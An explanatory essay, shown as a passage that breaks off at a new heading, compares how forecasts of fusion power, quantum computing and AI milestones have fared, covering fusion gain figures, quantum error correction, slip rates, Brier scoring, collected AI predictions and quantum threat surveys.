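# Lessons for AI Timelines from the Forecasting Records of Quantum Computing and Fusion

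## The milestones and how forecasts of them are scored

For decades, scientists, governments, companies and journalists have forecast when fusion power, quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI) would reach particular milestones. Fusion has a reputation for always being the same number of years away, and quantum computing has missed many predicted dates. AI researchers also promised too much too early for decades, before progress in their field began to outpace many forecasts. People deciding how far to trust today's AI forecasts look to the other two fields, but they disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

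A milestone here is a stated event whose date someone forecasts, such as the first fusion power on a grid. Many disagreements over who forecast well are about which event the forecast referred to.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. Most projects pursue the reaction between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei merge to form a helium nucleus and a free neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the lost mass appears as energy. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives this energy as 3.5 million electronvolts for the helium nucleus and 14.1 million for the neutron. The helium nucleus is electrically charged, so it can stay in the fuel and keep it hot. The neutron escapes with 80 per cent of the energy, and a power plant would have to catch it and use that energy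 to make steam.

Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to be very hot, dense enough, and confined for long enough. Physicists multiply these three quantities into one figure, the triple product. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel, uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, which is a thin, electrically charged gas, at around 150 million degrees Celsius. Laser fusion instead compresses the fuel suddenly. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and its walls give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a two-millimetre capsule, which makes the fuel inside implode (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *The Future of Ignition*, 2025).

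Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. For a laser machine, the denominator is the laser energy that strikes the target. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) passed Q = 1 on 5 December 2022, a decade after the date first planned. A slide in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. The same slide puts the electricity drawn from the grid at more than 300 to 400 megajoules, so the fusion energy released was about 1 per cent of the electricity used.

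The distance from gain in the fuel to net electricity follows from a short formula in Wurzel and Hsu's paper:

Q_eng = η_elec × η_E × (Q + 1) − 1

Q_eng, the engineering gain, is the electricity a plant sends to the grid for each unit it feeds back into its own machinery. η_E is the share of that fed-back electricity that ends up as heating energy, and η_elec is the share of the output heat that turbines convert into electricity. For laser fusion, Wurzel and Hsu take η_E as 0.1 and η_elec as 0.4. With those values, a laser plant breaks even on electricity only at Q = 24. A tokamak, with an η_E of 0.7, breaks even at about 2.6. A plant that only breaks even has no electricity to sell, so Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a Q of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers.

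The record is well short of that. In April 2025, NIF produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) still cited this as the record yield in March 2026. A planned upgrade aims at 30 megajoules or more, which would mean a gain of about 12. But the lasers are damaging their own optics, and *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reported that the damage had forced a temporary limit on laser energy.

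No magnetic machine has reached Q = 1. The European tokamak JET set the record of 0.67 in the 1990s, according to ITER's *FAQs*. JET's last two deuterium-tritium campaigns reached 0.33 and 0.37, though Wurzel and Hsu (2025) point out in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that the goal was long pulses rather than record gain.

Two tokamaks under construction should do better. ITER, a seven-partner project in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (Q = 10). By late November 2026 its builders had installed seven of the nine large modules that make up the machine, with the last two due by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). ITER will generate no electricity, and World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* puts its possible extra demand at 300 megawatts.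 Even if ITER met its design goal and had turbines running at 40 per cent efficiency, they would produce only about 200 megawatts of electricity, so it would still be a net consumer.

The other is SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. The company raised a further $1 billion in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). Later that month, Shankland wrote on the company's behalf that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" and that its design allows for a Q above 10 (*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). These are the developer's own claims, made before SPARC had run.

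### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Algorithms that use these combinations can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. The list of such problems is fairly short, so a quantum computer is not faster in general.

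The obstacle is noise. Heat or vibration easily scrambles the state of a physical qubit, which is one hardware unit, such as a trapped atom or a superconducting circuit. If each operation goes wrong once in a thousand times, a calculation of 2,415 operations has about a 9 per cent chance of running without a fault. Reducing the error rate to a tenth of that level raises the chance to about 79 per cent. Engineers achieve such reductions through error correction, which spreads the information of one logical qubit over several physical qubits and repeatedly checks those for signs of a fault without reading the protected information.

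The calculation with 2,415 operations is real, though the one-in-a-thousand starting point above is only an illustration. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes how a team from IBM and the University of Chicago ran that many two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, with error rates about a tenth of the physical ones. In 15 minutes, the team finished a task beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers, and they could still check statistically that the output was reliable. In the same weeks, the company Quantinuum reported a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on its Helios processor, which *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) describes as a record low.

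Counts of logical qubits are unreliable milestones because research groups define the term differently. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) examines a machine with 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its code can detect errors but not correct them, so the operators have to discard the affected runs. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 97 physical qubits for 12 logical ones, and *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) notes that the researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the full computation. Microsoft and the company Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet before anyone calls it scalable, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies them to ten published studies. Until the field agrees on a standard like this, two honest judges could disagree about whether a forecast of "100 logical qubits by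 2028" had come true.

Factoring has no such trouble, which is a large part of why it became the standard test. RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could recover them efficiently. A typical RSA key is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. Anyone can check a claimed answer by multiplying the two factors, and the answer has obvious consequences for banks and governments. A machine able to break such encryption is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer.

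Nobody has built one. Published designs for the attack require billions of operations, far more than the IBM run did, but estimates of how many physical qubits it needs have fallen steeply. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, whom Rojas quotes on the Helios result, thinks a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with "less than a million physical qubits".

### Artificial intelligence

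AI has no single physical quantity like Q, so forecasters have relied on several substitutes. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. A forecast such as "A system will score 90 per cent on this test by the end of 2027" is easy to judge, but a system may do well on a benchmark and poorly on the job it was meant to represent.

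Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about much larger milestones, and the main one in several surveys is high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is strict because a single remaining task is enough to delay the milestone. Other forecasts are about the automation of AI research, when AI systems do the work of the people who develop AI. Forecasters care about this because AI would then speed up its own development. Fusion has no equivalent, since a working reactor does not design the next one. Automation can range from writing code under supervision to replacing the best researchers altogether, so forecasters have to specify which degree they mean.

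As of December 2026, AI is the only one of the three technologies with a mass market. High-level machine intelligence has not arrived, but the strongest AI systems carry out long software tasks on their own, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

### Three events under one name

Forecasts in all three fields run together a laboratory demonstration, a working system and commercial use. The table sets out one version of each.

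| Field | Laboratory demonstration | Working system | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Energy gain above 1: lasers in 2022, magnetic machines not yet | A plant with net electricity: not yet | Plants that sell power at a profit: not yet |
| Quantum computing | A calculation beyond ordinary computers: done | A machine that factors a 2048-bit RSA number: not yet | Paid work that ordinary computers do worse: not yet |
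| AI | High scores on hard benchmarks: done for many | High-level machine intelligence: not yet | Mass market for less general systems: done |

In January 2026, *What Will 2026 Bring for the Fusion Energy World?* (Yurman, 2026) listed several fusion dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected SPARC to start in 2026, and Helion said it would deliver power to Microsoft by 2028. Conventional wisdom was that commercial plants would arrive in the mid-to-late 2030s, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority was aiming for 2040. These dates span fourteen years but don't contradict one another, because they refer to different milestones. A reader who remembers only "fusion by 2028" will later credit or blame the wrong people.

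Quantum computing has the same gap between demonstrations and useful tasks. For IBM's 15-minute run, the team picked a task because it was hard for ordinary computers, and no customer needed the answer. *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* (Becker, 2026) reports that scientists hope to beat ordinary machines at useful tasks in "the next few decades", which is consistent with a demonstration in 2026.

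AI has not followed this order, because companies sold AI products to enormous numbers of people long before any system came near the surveys' main milestone. A fusion company can't sell anything from its reactor until the reactor works. High-level machine intelligence is also defined by what machines *can* do, and employers might take years to act on it. A forecast of the capability is therefore separate from a forecast of mass unemployment, even when the same person makes both.

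### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster in January gives a 90 per cent chance that a new tokamak will start up by December, a 60 per cent chance that a quantum company will reach a certain number of logical qubits, and a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will pass a certain benchmark. The tokamak starts up, the quantum company misses its target, and the AI system passes.

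- Tokamak: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Quantum computer: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- AI benchmark: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

The forecaster's average score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. This is mostly because they doubted something that happened, and the scoring penalises excess scepticism as much as excess enthusiasm.

The score also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Scores cannot be used to compare people who answered different questions. Someone who gives commercial fusion a 1 per cent chance each year gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0001 for every year it fails to arrive, even though the forecast requires very little insight.

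Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. Testing this takes many forecasts. With only ten at 70 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 15 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer come true. Fusion and quantum computing have had few major milestones, and most published predictions give a date without a probability. As a result, much of the historical record has to be scored by the error in years rather than by calibration or the Brier score.

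Forecasts that are not yet due pose a harder problem. Suppose that in 2006 ten experts gave dates for grid fusion, evenly spread from 2011 to 2056. By the end of 2026, the dates up to 2026 have all failed, and the rest can't be scored yet. Every forecast that can be scored was too early, and this would be true even if the average expert eventually proves right, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until the event happens. AI has passed many of its smaller milestones, so its record can show errors in both directions. This difference alone may explain part of the contrast between AI's record and fusion's, and any count of missed fusion dates needs to allow for it.

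The slip rate gets round the wait, because it compares forecasts with each other and not with the event:

slip rate = (new date − old date) / (years elapsed between the two forecasts)

A slip rate of 0 means that the forecast date has not changed. A rate of 1 means that the event is getting no closer, as in the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. The joke implies a date of 2010 when told in 1980 and 2040 when told in 2010, so the date moves 30 years in 30 years. A rate below 0 means that the date is moving earlier. If a forecaster said 2040 in 2023 and says 2034 in 2026, the rate is −6/3, or −2.

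How far ITER's schedule has slipped depends heavily on the choice of milestone. ITER (2024) compared the project's 2016 plan with its 2024 plan. The start of deuterium-tritium operation moved from 2035 to 2039, a slip of four years in eight, or a rate of 0.5. Full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036, a rate of about 0.4. Deuterium-only operation stayed at about 2035, a rate close to 0. The old plan's headline milestone, a first plasma in 2025, has no counterpart in the new plan because the project replaced that brief low-energy test with a fuller start to research in 2034. A critic who treats the two as the same event gets a slip of nine years in eight, a rate above 1, while a defender can cite deuterium-only operation, which barely moved.

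If a slip rate s stayed constant, the real wait would be the announced wait divided by (1 − s). At a rate of 0.5, the 15 years that ITER announced in 2024 for deuterium-tritium operation would become 30, which would move the date to 2054. At a rate of 1, the wait would never end. This calculation is not a prediction, because two schedules are weak evidence that the rate is constant. A low slip rate also doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate, since a team can repeat the same wrong date every year until that date arrives.

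Some forecasts hold only if a stated condition is met, such as a level of funding. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, argues that fusion stayed thirty years away largely for lack of money, because budgets collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s and the American programme stagnated for twenty years. If a forecaster wrote "thirty years, given steady funding" and the funding stopped, the forecast was never tested. This defence is fair only if the condition was in the original forecast, since a condition added afterwards can excuse any miss. Money also does not explain everything. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director Kim Budil recalled that John Nuckolls, who pioneered laser fusion there in the 1960s, expected to need about 1,000 joules of laser energy. NIF needed two million joules.

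One can also forecast from the outside, by looking at how similar cases turned out. Suppose a builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. The family could check the builder's schedule line by line, or it could ask the neighbours, who report that fifteen of the twenty kitchens on the street ran late. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar to the family's own, and the 75 per cent that ran late is the base rate. The base rate includes the effects of problems that schedules leave out, such as late deliveries and rotten floorboards. But perhaps this builder has fitted eight kitchens and only two ran late. The family then has two correct base rates, 75 and 25 per cent, and has to decide which set of kitchens its own most resembles. Someone who discounts AI forecasts because of fusion's record makes the same sort of decision, by putting AI in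 a class of technologies that experts kept calling close. AI would also fit in a class that excludes fusion, technologies that already sell.

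## Predictions collected from print

One way to test the joke about fusion is to collect published predictions and see how the predicted dates changed over time. Researchers have done this for fusion and for AI. Both collections have faults, and one widely repeated finding about AI came from a spreadsheet error, but they show how expectations changed over several decades.

### Fusion in 45 documents

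In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) searched for published remarks about how long fusion would take and found 45 usable documents from 1985 to 2022. They separated remarks about a demonstration plant, meaning the first fusion power on a grid, from remarks about the first commercial plant. Where a document gave a range, they used the midpoint. They fitted lines and curves to the predicted waiting times.

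In their summary, fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 now. They conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking". The four figures match their fitted curve for demonstration plants in 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, so adding each figure to its year gives a predicted date.

| Year | Stated wait (years) | Implied date | Slip rate over the previous ten years |
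|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

In the first of these decades, the predicted date receded by almost two years per year, faster than the joke implies. In the second, it receded by almost exactly one year per year, as the joke implies. It held still only after 2012. Over the full thirty years, the date receded by 28.5 years, an average slip rate of 0.95. Takeda and colleagues see accelerating progress in these numbers, but a sceptic could fairly say they confirm the joke for all but the last decade.

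The figure for 1992 is not very reliable, because only one of the 23 remarks about demonstration plants dates from before 2000, a sentence in a 1989 report that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The fitted curve is a parabola that peaks in 2006. Because a parabola is symmetric, the fall in predicted waits after 2006, when there are plenty of documents, largely determines the rise before it, when there are hardly any.

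A straight line gives a more direct test. If fusion were always the same number of years away, the line through the stated waits would be flat. The implied date is the year of writing plus the wait, so the slip rate is 1 plus the slope of the line. The slope is −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial plants, which gives slip rates of about 0.75 and 0.57. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the table give them correctly.) Neither slope is statistically significant. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so even if the true wait had never changed, chance alone would produce slopes at least this steep in about one sample in five or six. The straight-line test therefore does not rule out the joke. The curved fits are significant, but they show that waits grew and then shrank, which can happen with little overall progress.

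Another problem is that some entries are not forecasts. Takeda and colleagues searched for phrases such as "years away" and "always years", which also picked up the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. At least ten of the 26 entries for commercial plants are versions of that joke. For example, the physicist Francis Chen set out in a 2011 book "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", and Takeda and colleagues entered this as a forecast of 50 years.

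Their defence is that a writer's choice between the 30-, 40- and 50-year versions of the joke reflects the writer's own expectations. This may be partly right, because the number has changed over time. According to the Institute for Progress, physicists in the 1970s said that a reactor was always 20 years away. In the entries that Takeda and colleagues collected, the number is 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and mostly 30 after that. Still, part of the apparent improvement in commercial forecasts is a change in the number people use when they tell the joke.

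Other entries have smaller defects. The 2005 and 2012 editions of one book contain the same sentence predicting fusion on the grid "within 30 years", so the predicted date is seven years later in the second. Several authors wrote "at least" 25 or 50 years, and the analysis treats these minimums as best guesses. One entry for grid electricity is the date of ITER's first burning plasma, although ITER will not generate electricity.

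The recent remarks about demonstration plants are firmer evidence, since there are more of them and few are jokes. The seven from 2005 to 2012 put a plant about 27 years away on average, and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 about 19. The expected wait shortened, but the implied date still slipped from about 2035 to about 2040 in thirteen years, a slip rate of roughly 0.4. Takeda and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether private companies caused the shorter estimates or merely benefited from them.

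Shutaro Takeda also has a stake in the answer, as a co-founder of the fusion company Kyoto Fusioneering. In May 2026 he told Gizmodo, for the article *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. His data ended in 2022, which would put fusion in 2040. Taken literally, "now" moves the date to 2044, a slip rate of exactly 1.

### Fusion forecasts before 1985

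The best-known early date comes from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. In his speech, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) later reprinted in a commemorative booklet, Bhabha ventured to predict that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within the next twenty years. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and added that when some colleagues found it highly optimistic, Bhabha insisted he was being conservative.

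At the next conference, in 1958, someone at a press meeting asked Bhabha how long it would take now. He answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. His slip rate was therefore close to zero, but if he meant electricity, he was wrong by more than half a century. A later IAEA retrospective argues that he was right "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had confined a hot plasma that gave off neutrons. This is generous, since Bhabha also said the method would solve the world's energy problem forever, which no laboratory plasma has done.

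Much of the early optimism came from a comparison with fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Bhabha reminded his audience that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old. In Inside Science's *Fusion in the Early Years* (2017), Dennis Whyte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalls that fission had gone quickly from the laboratory to submarines, and that people thought fusion might take about five years. They were misled by a reference class with only one member.

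Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, explained why in *Peaceful Uses of Fusion* (Teller, 1958). Operators can control a fission reaction by slowing and absorbing neutrons, but fusion fuel can release its energy slowly only as a very thin gas, which has to be confined. Teller thought fusion might not make economic sense before the end of the twentieth century, and he was right. But in the same passage he expected a machine that produced more electricity than it consumed in "several more years", and 68 years later nobody has built one. He foresaw that radiation damage and remote maintenance would make a power plant expensive, but he badly underestimated the physics problems that had to be solved first.

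Other scientists made similar errors about the early steps. At the 1958 conference, John Cockcroft agreed with his British colleague Peter Thonemann that break-even might take ten years, and that it would take at least another ten to find out whether an economic power station was practicable. According to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, the American engineer David Rose thought in 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years, with grid power perhaps 20 to 30 years after that. This would put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003.

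Post (1971), in *Fusion*, gave the shortest timeline in this group. Richard Post, who worked on fusion at Livermore, expected first applications in the 1980s and thought that the economic side would be "in full swing by 1990". His prediction depended on budgets growing and on the next five years of plasma confinement experiments going well. Paz-Soldan's defence of fusion, that the money never came, is fair to Post because he stated the funding condition at the time, though money alone would not have met the condition on experiments.

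One person's forecast can depend on the occasion. In a 2010 talk Ed Moses, then director of NIF, said that its laser design could bring "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*. The collection by Takeda and colleagues lists a text by Moses from the same year as a forecast of 20 years.

Peter Turchi, a physicist who spent 60 years around fusion research, gives a more pessimistic rule than the joke. He writes in *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) that the reactor was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. The predicted date therefore slipped two years for every year that passed, a slip rate of 2. Turchi was working from memory, and the published remarks since 2005 don't fit his rule, but predicted waits did grow much longer between the 1950s and about 2000.

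### AI in 95 predictions

AI's early forecasts were just as bold. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* lists this alongside two other predictions. The mathematician I. J. Good, also writing in 1965, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1988, gave a date of 2010.

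In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a much larger set. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, again taking the middle of any range. He did not adjust the date if the predictor meant something short of human level or well beyond it.

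The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions shared the faults of the failed ones. They discuss a common explanation, which is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't be disproved during the researcher's career. They also thought the task was unsuited to experts, because people become good at judgements that they make repeatedly and whose results they soon see, and nobody predicting human-level AI had either advantage.

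Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones falling in the 16-to-25-year range. Katja Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the column they had used recorded how each person had reached the date, not whether that person was an expert. The label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Several people, among them Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

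Kaj Sotala accepted the correction in a post with the same title (Sotala, 2016). The finding still circulates because *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated it. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation, the groups differed considerably. Among researchers who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of this last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little.

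Sotala still thinks that experts are poor at dating AI, because their predictions conflict and many have failed. The conflict means that most individual dates are wrong, but as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out, the middle of the range could still be useful. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, with the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. By every reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus, an outsider, proved far more accurate.

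Another suspicion was that predictors wanted AI to arrive in time to save them from death. The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict such technologies will arrive at the very end of their own expected lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict shorter waits, but in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* the correlation between age and wait was −0.017, practically zero. A rough estimate in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* is that most predictors expected to live to see AI, but people in mid-career who predict something about twenty years off would expect that even without a fear of death.

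AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, had also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey averages that the original collectors had counted as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The group recorded the year after which a person implied that AI was more likely than not, which had a median of 2037, and the year until which a person implied that it was less likely than not, which had a median of 2033. Both years are still ahead, so it is too soon to say whether the typical prediction was early or late.

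The predicted waits barely depended on when people wrote. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions, and the correlation between the year of writing and the wait was only 0.13. This implies a slip rate of about 1, so AI's published record up to the early 2010s looked much like fusion's. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. Even so, someone who judged the two fields in 2012 by their published dates alone would have had little reason to expect AI to progress faster than fusion.

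The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. The early forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones.

### Quantum computing has only partial lists

No comparable dataset seems to exist for quantum computing. In 2018 the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov wrote that optimists expected a useful machine in 5 to 10 years and more cautious experts in 20 to 30. He added that people had been saying such things for two decades. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) asked which expert had said 5 to 10 years in 1998, and whether anyone had listed who had predicted quantum computers, when they made the prediction, and for what year.

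*Prediction Track Record Timeline* sorts quantum predictions by outcome and concludes that nearly every one whose deadline has passed was wrong or disputed. But its only labels are "failed", "disputed", "delayed" and "pending". It has no label for predictions that came true, including those of sceptics who correctly said that nothing would happen by a certain year. The list may well be right that companies and consultants promised too much, but it can't show how often quantum forecasts fail, because that would require counting the successes too.

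A bet is a better record because it preserves both opinions. In April 2023 John Mattsson offered to bet $2,050 that no quantum computer would break RSA-2048 before 2050 (Mattsson, 2023), and Bernstein accepted. Bernstein later recalled that, the same year, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that a publicly known machine would do so by 2032, and the same chance that a secret one would by 2029 (Bernstein, 2026). These forecasts have a clear milestone, a date and a probability. A few hundred such forecasts from the 1990s onwards would settle his question to Dyakonov.

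### Who publishes a date, and which dates people remember

People who expect AI within a decade have a more urgent reason to write about it than people who expect little to happen for eighty years, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a related effect with ten imagined authors, each writing a book about the year 2050 and each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, so someone collecting predictions will record their dates and never learn that the others had a view.

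Collectors can also leave out sceptics who did state their views. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The original MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but omitted Kapor's.

AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing public statements with surveys, in which similar people were asked for their predictions. The median prediction was 2051 in AI researchers' public statements and 2062 in one set of interviews with AI researchers. For AGI researchers, the survey date was seven years later in one comparison and two years earlier in another. Surveys gave later dates in about half of the seven comparisons, and AI Impacts put the overall effect at less than a decade. It suspected a larger bias, of around two decades,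 because optimists are more likely to enter a field, and surveying everyone in the field would not remove this bias. Both estimates are rough guesses, and Takeda and colleagues made no such comparison for fusion.

People then remember only some of the published forecasts. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that nearly all the scientists in Geneva thought practical fusion was many years off, yet Bhabha's forecast of twenty years is the one people still quote. Simon's twenty-year forecast is also still quoted, although a survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the 1970s found that most computer scientists expected a much longer wait. The foreword to the IAEA's booklet misreports Teller as predicting that fusion power would be possible before the end of the century, when he had warned that it might not be.

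Forecasts also become harder to find once a technology succeeds. Turchi recalls that engineers used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always thirty years away. It now drives hundreds of spacecraft. People stop telling the joke once a technology works, so the jokes still told are all about technologies that haven't arrived.

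## Repeated surveys of experts

Collections of published predictions leave out people who never published their views. A survey can reach some of them. If the organisers ask experts the same question every year, readers can also see whether the expected date stays the same or moves later. Quantum computing and AI both have surveys of this kind. In fusion, the regular survey covers the companies trying to build the reactors.

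### The odds of a code-breaking machine

The longest series of expert surveys on quantum computing began in 2019. The security company evolutionQ runs it, and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that advises the financial sector, publishes it. Michele Mosca, who co-founded evolutionQ, and his colleague Marco Piani ask specialists how likely someone is to build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number within a day. The specialists answer for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, and the question has stayed the same throughout.

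Respondents choose one of seven answers, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1 per cent) to "extremely likely" (above 99 per cent). Some answers cover much wider ranges than others. "Very unlikely" covers 1 to 5 per cent, while "about 50 per cent" covers 30 to 70. To summarise the answers, Mosca and Piani average them twice, first using the bottom of each range and then the top. They call the second average "optimistic", meaning that the machine comes sooner.

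For example, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) lists the probabilities that 32 respondents chose for the next ten years. Four chose below 1 per cent, 11 chose 1 to 5 per cent, 7 chose 5 to 30 per cent, 5 chose about 50 per cent, 3 chose above 70 per cent and 2 chose above 95 per cent.

- Lower average: (4 × 0 + 11 × 1 + 7 × 5 + 5 × 30 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 95) / 32 = 19 per cent
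- Upper average: (4 × 1 + 11 × 5 + 7 × 30 + 5 × 70 + 3 × 95 + 2 × 99) / 32 = 34 per cent

The result, 19–34 per cent, is a range only because the experts' answers were themselves ranges, and it is not a margin of error. The experts disagreed far more widely than it suggests, with some thinking the machine almost impossible within ten years and others thinking it almost certain.

| Survey | Respondents | Average chance within ten years (%) | Respondents below 5% | Respondents at about 50% or more |
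|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27 | 20 | 9 |
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31 | 20 | 10 |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34 | 15 | 10 |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49 | 7 | 13 |

The 2022 row comes from Mosca and Piani (2022), *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022*. For 2023, the lower average and the counts come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, and the upper average comes from the executive summary by Mosca and Piani (2024), *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*. The latest range comes from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which appeared in March 2026. The counts for that year come from a review by Ivezic (2026), also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, and they reproduce the institute's range. However, Ivezic gives the lower average for 2024 as 14 per cent, while the institute gives 19. The upper average for the five-year horizon was 14 per cent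 that year, so he may have taken the figure from the wrong column. His figure makes the latest rise in the lower average look 50 per cent larger than it was.

The averages are also well above the median answers. In 2022, half the panel put the ten-year chance below 5 per cent, and a minority of much higher answers pulled the average up. By 2025 the median had risen to about 30 per cent.

### How much the experts changed their minds

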